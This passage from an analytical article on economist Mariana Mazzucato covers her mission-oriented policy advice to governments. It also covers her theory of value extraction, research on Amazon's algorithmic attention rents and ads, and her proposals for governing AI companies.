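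This is a good reply to the charge that officials don't know enough, but it doesn't address Coyle's point about incentives. A capable official may still keep a failing mission alive because a minister has staked their reputation on it. Mazzucato recommends bringing scientists into agencies for a few years, mainly as a way to add expertise. This would also help with incentives, because a scientist who will return to a university has less to lose by closing a project than an official whose career depends on it.

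IIPP has also tried to measure capacity. In 2025 it launched a Public Sector Capabilities Index for city governments, which Mazzucato presented with her colleague Rainer Kattel, according to posts shared by Kattel (2025). If the index works, researchers could check whether more capable cities run better missions. That link should be weaker if Coyle's objection is right than if Mazzucato's argument is.

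The most direct comparison so far of missions with ordinary innovation policy is a simulation. In 2023 Mazzucato, the Italian economist Giovanni Dosi and three colleagues used a computer model of an economy to compare subsidies and tax breaks for firms with more active policies, such as public research firms and a public laboratory. For the same money, the active policies produced better growth, provided that the government was patient and willing to bear the risk. Much of Kay and Coyle's concern is that governments may not meet that condition.

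### Advice beyond Brussels

In 2018 Mazzucato co-chaired a commission at UCL on turning the British government's four "grand challenges" into missions. Ministers set several, including one to halve the energy use of new buildings by 2030. Mazzucato had written that missions would survive political cycles if they addressed challenges widely agreed to be important, but in March 2021, after a change of ministers within the same party, the government abandoned the industrial strategy that contained them.

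Labour then took up the language of missions. Keir Starmer announced five missions in 2023 and brought them into government the following year. One was to secure the highest sustained growth in the G7 group of rich countries. Mazzucato objected that growth is a result of missions done well, not a mission itself. Her objection follows from her criteria, because a growth target doesn't identify any problem for different sectors to solve.

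Mazzucato's advice led to the creation of a public investment bank in Scotland. She sat on the Scottish government's council of economic advisers from 2015 to 2022 and argued for a bank that would make long-term loans in pursuit of missions. The Scottish National Investment Bank opened in November 2020, and the government planned to give it £2 billion over ten years. One of its missions is a fair transition to net-zero emissions by 2045, which officials can measure. Another is to use innovation to help people flourish by 2040, but there is no obvious way to tell whether the bank has achieved this, so almost any sound investment in a new technology could qualify.

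Her international work has influenced what governments discuss more than what they spend. From 2020 to 2023 she chaired the World Health Organization's Council on the Economics of Health for All, which urged governments to treat health spending as a long-term investment and to judge economic policy by its effect on health. The organisation's member states passed a resolution on the subject in 2024, but each still sets its own health spending.

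The Global Commission on the Economics of Water, which she co-chaired from 2022 to 2024, proposed five missions. The clearest was that by 2030 no child should die from unsafe water. This is as bold and measurable as anything in her 2018 report, but the commission had no power to make anyone responsible for achieving it, whereas Kennedy could assign the moon landing to NASA.

During Brazil's 2024 presidency of the G20 group of large economies, Mazzucato and the economist Vera Songwe led a group of experts that called on members to align their industrial and financial policies with the goal of limiting warming to 1.5°C. The G20 can't bind its members to do so either. In South Africa, she has belonged to the president's economic advisory council since 2019, and she represented President Cyril Ramaphosa on a G20 taskforce in 2025. Such councils advise collectively, so it is hard to trace any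 particular decision to her.

*The Common Good Economy* (2026) shares its central idea with an article Mazzucato published in 2023. She wants governments to start from shared goals, whereas economists usually define public goods by what markets fail to supply. She also wants governments to care as much about how they pursue those goals as about what they achieve. That means involving the people affected, sharing knowledge and rewards, and being open about results. Conditions on public money are one way to share the rewards. The approach could make missions fairer, but it also gives them more to get right. The European missions already show how consultation and shared control can become cumbersome.

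In September 2026, the month she met Mexico's president, Claudia Sheinbaum, Mazzucato complained in the German economics magazine *Surplus* that governments apply her ideas wrongly. Labour's growth mission is a fair example. The complaint would be too convenient if it excused every disappointing result, but her published criteria for missions limit when she can make it. The European cities mission follows those criteria closely, with a numerical target, a deadline and many ways to reach the goal, so its results in 2030 will be a reasonable test of her idea.

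## From economic rents to digital platforms and AI

Mazzucato's work on technology companies grew out of the old economic question of which activities create wealth and which only move it around. She took it up in *The Value of Everything* (2018), her first book after moving to UCL. In the book, she argues that economists have largely stopped asking this question, and that banks, drug companies and digital platforms have benefited as a result.

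### Who creates value

Earlier economists disagreed about where to draw what Mazzucato calls the "production boundary", which separates productive work from everything else. François Quesnay and his followers in eighteenth-century France thought only work on the land produced a surplus. Adam Smith added manufacturing but left out servants, lawyers and opera singers, because their work left nothing lasting. David Ricardo thought landlords took a growing share of output without adding to it, and Karl Marx traced profit to workers' unpaid labour.

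From the 1870s, economists such as William Stanley Jevons and Léon Walras replaced these theories with one based on preferences, in which a good is worth what buyers will pay for a little more of it and people in a competitive market earn what their contribution is worth. Mazzucato objects that this becomes circular when people use it to defend high incomes. For example, a bank's defenders justify its income by the value it produces, then cite the income as evidence of that value. In a talk quoted in P2P Foundation's *Mariana Mazzucato on Rethinking Value*, she says this has made it easier for value extraction to "masquerade" as value creation.

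Her best evidence comes from national accounts. Under the 1968 international rules, the margin between the interest banks charge and the interest they pay added nothing to GDP. A 1993 revision let countries count part of it as final output. Suppose a bank lends at 6% and pays savers 2%. If its competitors disappear and it raises the loan rate to 7%, its measured output rises by a quarter at current prices, although borrowers get the same service. By contrast, statisticians value most government services at what they cost, so a state school can't show a surplus however well it teaches.

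The charge is less fair to economists in general, whose textbooks explain at length why a price can differ from what something is worth to society, as when a factory pollutes for free or a monopolist overcharges. Mazzucato also has to say where extraction begins, which is difficult even for the bank, since part of its margin pays for finding out which borrowers are likely to repay. O'Reilly Media's *Rising Tide Rents and Robber Baron Rents* quotes a definition by Mazzucato and her UCL colleague Josh Ryan-Collins, in which rent is whatever part of a reward exceeds the recipient's "contribution to value creation". The definition doesn't include a method for measuring that contribution, which anyone applying it would need.

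"Mapping modern economic rents" (2023), which she wrote with Ryan-Collins and Giorgos Gouzoulis, tries to avoid this problem by sorting rents into "the good, the bad, and the grey areas". A patent might fund research that nobody would otherwise do, like the temporary technological rent in her 2002 model, or it might mainly keep rivals out. Asking what an income pays for and how long it lasts is more practical than looking for a single boundary, but disputes are most likely in the grey areas, where the sorting helps least. Digital platforms seemed better suited to measuring extraction, because a platform records what its users search for, what it shows them and what they choose.

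### From data to "digital feudalism"

Mazzucato's article *Let's make private data into a public good*, published in *MIT Technology Review* in June 2018, applied the book's argument to Google and Facebook. National accounts record internet platforms mainly through the advertising services they sell, but she doubted that ads add to national output at all, let alone to well-being. She proposed that a public repository should own citizens' data and sell it to the technology companies. In an interview excerpted in The Living Library's *Is the Government More Entrepreneurial Than You Think?*, she defended the idea on the grounds that the data come from citizens, who also paid for the underlying technology.

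Some critics shared her dislike of the companies but objected to her remedy. Balkan (2018), in *Out of the frying pan and into the fire*, called her criticisms "spot on" but argued that a public good can't rest on routine violations of human rights. Another reply, *Mariana Mazzucato's proposals for data governance are concerning*, points out that people short of money may feel forced to sell their privacy, which is one reason the law makes it hard to sign away fundamental rights. It also warns of surveillance partnerships between companies and the state. These objections are strong because a repository would change who profits from the data without reducing how much anyone collects, and a government that earned money from personal data would have a reason to want more of it.

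In *Preventing digital feudalism*, Mazzucato (2019) shifted the argument from data to rents. She wrote that Adam Smith's free market was free from rents, not from the state, and that platforms were using publicly funded technology to extract rents. Sascha Meinrath, James Losey and Victor Pickard had already used "digital feudalism" as the title of an article in 2011. Mazzucato popularised the term, although she says in a 2025 article for Project Syndicate that she coined it in 2019.

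An obvious weakness of the comparison with feudalism is that an Amazon shopper, unlike a medieval serf tied to the lord's land, can open another website in seconds. Mazzucato therefore had to explain why people stay when the service gets worse.

### One page of search results

*Public value and platform governance*, a working paper Mazzucato wrote with Josh Entsminger and Rainer Kattel, distinguishes "network monopoly rents" from "algorithmic rents". A platform can earn network rents because buyers and sellers attract each other. Algorithmic rents depend on the platform's control over what users see.

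Mazzucato developed the idea of algorithmic rents with the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly and the economist Ilan Strauss. The Omidyar Network, set up by eBay's founder, Pierre Omidyar, funded the project. "Algorithmic attention rents", a 2024 article in *Data & Policy*, is the main statement of the theory. An algorithmic attention rent is income a platform gains by ranking results to steer users towards what pays the platform rather than what serves them best.

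*Sponsored is the New Organic* (2024) uses a search for baby wipes on Amazon to show how this can happen. Shoppers don't have time to compare every pack, so they rely on the order in which Amazon lists them. Amazon bases the unpaid, or "organic", part of that order largely on what earlier shoppers clicked on and bought. Products near the top are therefore often good enough, and shoppers get used to choosing from them.

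On this page, however, the first four results were ads, and the sponsored products cost 37% more on average than the organic ones. Amazon labels its ads, but the study cites a survey in which almost half of the site's customers couldn't tell them apart from organic results.

Sellers get these places through an auction, as *The Welfare Effects of Sponsored Product Advertising* (Yu, 2024) explains. They bid on a search term, and each time a shopper clicks on an ad, its seller pays Amazon the next-highest bid. Suppose that bid is $1 and one click in five leads to a sale. The seller then pays $5 in advertising for every pack sold this way, and must either charge more or accept a smaller profit. The product ranked first in the organic order now appears fifth, so its seller has a reason to bid too, to win back a position that used to be free.

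Economists who doubt that such rents can last say that competition is "just a click away", because shoppers who get poor results will go elsewhere. In *Amazon's Algorithmic Rents* (2024), Strauss, O'Reilly and Mazzucato reply that shoppers use the ranking to judge what is available. If the ranking gets worse, they may not notice, because they never see the better product further down. Sellers stay on Amazon because their customers are still there.

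### What the Amazon data show

*Behind the Clicks* (Rock, Strauss and colleagues, 2023), a working paper Mazzucato co-wrote, tested whether shoppers behave this way. The team published the final version in 2024. Using more than 2,000 Amazon searches and the three most-clicked products from each, they estimated how far clicks depended on a product's price, quality, relevance and prominence on screen. The most-clicked ads were 17% more expensive than the most-clicked organic results and a third less relevant to the search.

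Both prominence and relevance strongly predicted clicks. In the five most prominent places, four of which usually hold ads, shoppers were less sensitive to price and relevance than elsewhere. The earlier working paper included the stronger claim that neither price nor relevance had a significant effect in those places.

The sample contains only products that many people clicked on, so it leaves out prominent ads that shoppers ignored and may overstate the effect of prominence. But Yu, who was not involved in the project, found similar results using data from over a million searches in 2022. A product's position affected its sales, and products in the top ads cost 16% more than comparable organic results. Yu also found that advertised products were often cheaper to make or supply, but the cost of the ads cancelled out this advantage.

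Yu then built a model of shoppers, sellers and Amazon to estimate what would happen if organic results replaced all the ads. The answer depends on the commission that Amazon takes on each sale:

| Effect of removing ads | Amazon keeps its commission the same | Amazon resets its commission |
|---|---|---|
| Shoppers' gain from buying, beyond the price paid | Up 12.6% | Down 4.3% |
| Sellers' profits | Up 14.1% | Down 8.4% |

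In the right-hand column, Amazon raises its commission by 4.7 percentage points, which more than cancels the benefit. Amazon could therefore collect much of the money in another way, which supports Mazzucato's view that it has power over its sellers. It also means that banning ads could leave most people worse off. Yu finds that shoppers and sellers would both do best with some ads, though fewer than Amazon shows now. Ads are most useful in markets with many new products, which have no sales history to raise their organic ranking.

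That last finding also makes rent harder to measure. In *Can advertising on Amazon create harms?*, Strauss (2024) judges ads against the organic ranking. But Amazon designs that ranking too, and Yu finds that it only moderately matches what shoppers value. Dash, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) argue more generally, in *Antitrust, Amazon, and Algorithmic Auditing*, that a neutral version of a platform often doesn't exist and that customers' preferences may themselves depend on how the platform presents its products. The evidence that Amazon's ads push up prices is fairly good, but nobody can yet say how much of its advertising income is rent.

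The same group has also looked beyond Amazon. Strauss, Yang and Mazzucato (2026), in *"Rich-Get-Richer"?*, used data on more than 100,000 creators who sell content to fans through Patreon. Patreon does little to help new fans find them, so most creators depend on attention they win on other platforms. The study fits a power law to their earnings:

$$p(x) \propto x^{-\alpha}$$

Here $p(x)$ describes how common earnings of $x$ are, and a lower $\alpha$ means a few creators earn more of the total. For creators who used Instagram, $\alpha$ fell from about 2.1 in 2021 to 1.84 in 2024. So among high earners, the share of creators above any given income who earned more than twice that income rose from about 47% to 56%.

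Instagram came to rely more on algorithmic recommendations over this period, which may explain the change. But a creator's income also depends on how many viewers become paying fans and how much each fan pays, and the study can't separate these factors from the algorithm's effect. Many of the biggest earners, whose incomes matter most for $\alpha$, hide what they earn, so the researchers had to estimate it. The result is compatible with the theory of attention rents but adds little support to it.

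### Making platforms publish their figures

Mazzucato's main remedy is compulsory disclosure, which she, Strauss, O'Reilly and Ryan-Collins set out in "Regulating Big Tech" (2023). Companies listed on American stock markets publish detailed financial accounts, but these contain little about services that users get for free. The four want large platforms to report the figures they use internally to manage users' attention, and how they make money from it. In Amazon's case, this could include how much of the first screen ads take up and how far they push down the best organic result. Regulators could then see a service getting worse before its customers left.

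The research on Amazon shows why this would help. Yu had to copy search results six times a day for two months, estimate sales from products' popularity rankings, and work without the relevance scores Amazon uses in its auctions. With better data, outsiders could check claims about rents without having to rely on models.

Publication alone probably wouldn't change much for shoppers, many of whom already overlook the "sponsored" label. It would do more if a regulator had the power to act on the figures, for instance by limiting the number of ads.

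### Her proposals for AI

Mazzucato applied her wider argument about the state to AI in a 2022 IIPP working paper with Entsminger, the former Dutch member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake and the policy researcher Sébastien Krier. The paper calls on governments to steer AI towards public goals as well as limit its harms. She has also served on a UNESCO expert group on AI. In a 2022 article with Gabriela Ramos, then a senior UNESCO official, she promoted the organisation's recommendation on the ethics of AI, which member states had adopted in 2021. With the economist Fausto Gernone, she argued in 2024 that the European Union's AI Act was necessary but not enough, because governments should also help develop the technology.

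Her most specific proposals came in February 2025. The British government had just published a plan to expand publicly controlled computing power twentyfold by 2030 and use AI throughout public services, with £14 billion in commitments from technology firms. Mazzucato and Tommaso Valletti, a former chief competition economist at the European Commission, criticised it in *Governing AI for the public interest* (2025), which Arab News republished. They complained that governments usually offer technology companies generous deals without conditions and then struggle with the consequences. Without better rules, they warned, AI systems could follow Amazon and Google into extracting attention rents, and the quality of information would suffer. They proposed:

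| Proposal | Reason |
|---|---|
| Compulsory audits of algorithms | To reveal how AI systems make money from users' attention |
| Public investment in small and medium-sized firms | Large technology companies already have money and scale |
| A windfall tax to fund open-source AI and public innovation | AI companies profit from data taken from the open internet |
| Public AI infrastructure | Amazon, Google and Microsoft control 67% of the cloud computing market |
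| Considering a reversal of Google's takeover of DeepMind | Britain lost an independent AI company |

The audits follow most directly from her research. The windfall tax doesn't fit well with the reason she and Valletti give for it. If it falls on profits, a company that spends all its income on building new models would pay nothing, however much it had gained from public data. A charge for using the data would fit their argument better, though it would be harder to calculate.

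Undoing the DeepMind takeover is also hard to reconcile with Mazzucato's principle that rewards should follow contributions. Google bought the company in 2014 and has paid for its research since, so it has a good claim to much of DeepMind's current value.

They also quoted economists' estimates of how much AI would raise productivity, ranging from Daron Acemoglu's figure of at most 0.07% a year to Philippe Aghion's 1.3%. Acemoglu based his figure on studies of much weaker systems than those now in use, so it looks too low. If the gains are larger, who receives them matters more.

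By 2026 her language about rents had become stronger. According to a summary of her May interview on Bloomberg's Odd Lots podcast, *Mariana Mazzucato Thinks We Need More Moonshots* (2026), she put the rents of the big AI companies in the trillions. This can't be right as an annual figure, because Amazon, Apple, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together made well under $1 trillion in profit from all their businesses in 2025. Investors do value such companies in the trillions, but they do so because of the profits they expect in future, and a high share price doesn't show that those profits will be unearned.

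Her other points in the interview are easier to defend. She worried about AI companies hiring researchers away from universities and government, which would leave fewer people able to check the companies' work. She also described "bots fighting bots" in American healthcare, where hospitals use AI to claim payments and insurers use it to refuse them. If each side's software cancels out the other's, patients gain nothing and the companies selling it still get paid. This is a clear example of value extraction that doesn't require a monopoly.

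Mazzucato has no known public position on the risk of AI causing a catastrophe or escaping human control.

### Will AI companies follow the platforms?

In 2024, Strauss predicted, more bluntly than Mazzucato, that companies selling chatbots would have to make them worse to earn a profit. So far, chatbots have instead improved, while the price of any given level of performance has fallen steeply.

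Falling prices suggest strong competition, but they don't rule out extraction later. Amazon also put growth ahead of profit for years. Its advertising revenue grew from less than $3 billion in 2016 to $47 billion in 2023, after shoppers and sellers had come to depend on the company. The price of a fixed level of performance is also weak evidence of what companies can charge for their best models or what cloud providers earn from renting out computers.

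The forecast is less convincing for businesses that pay for AI by usage. They can test several models on their own work and switch when one gets worse, which Amazon's shoppers find hard to do. People who use a free chatbot are in a weaker position because they often get one recommendation rather than a page of results, so they have even less to compare it with.

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States in early 2026, and said that they would be labelled and wouldn't influence ChatGPT's answers. An audit could detect such influence by checking whether ChatGPT recommends advertisers' products more often than equally good alternatives. Prices wouldn't reveal it, because the service would still be free.
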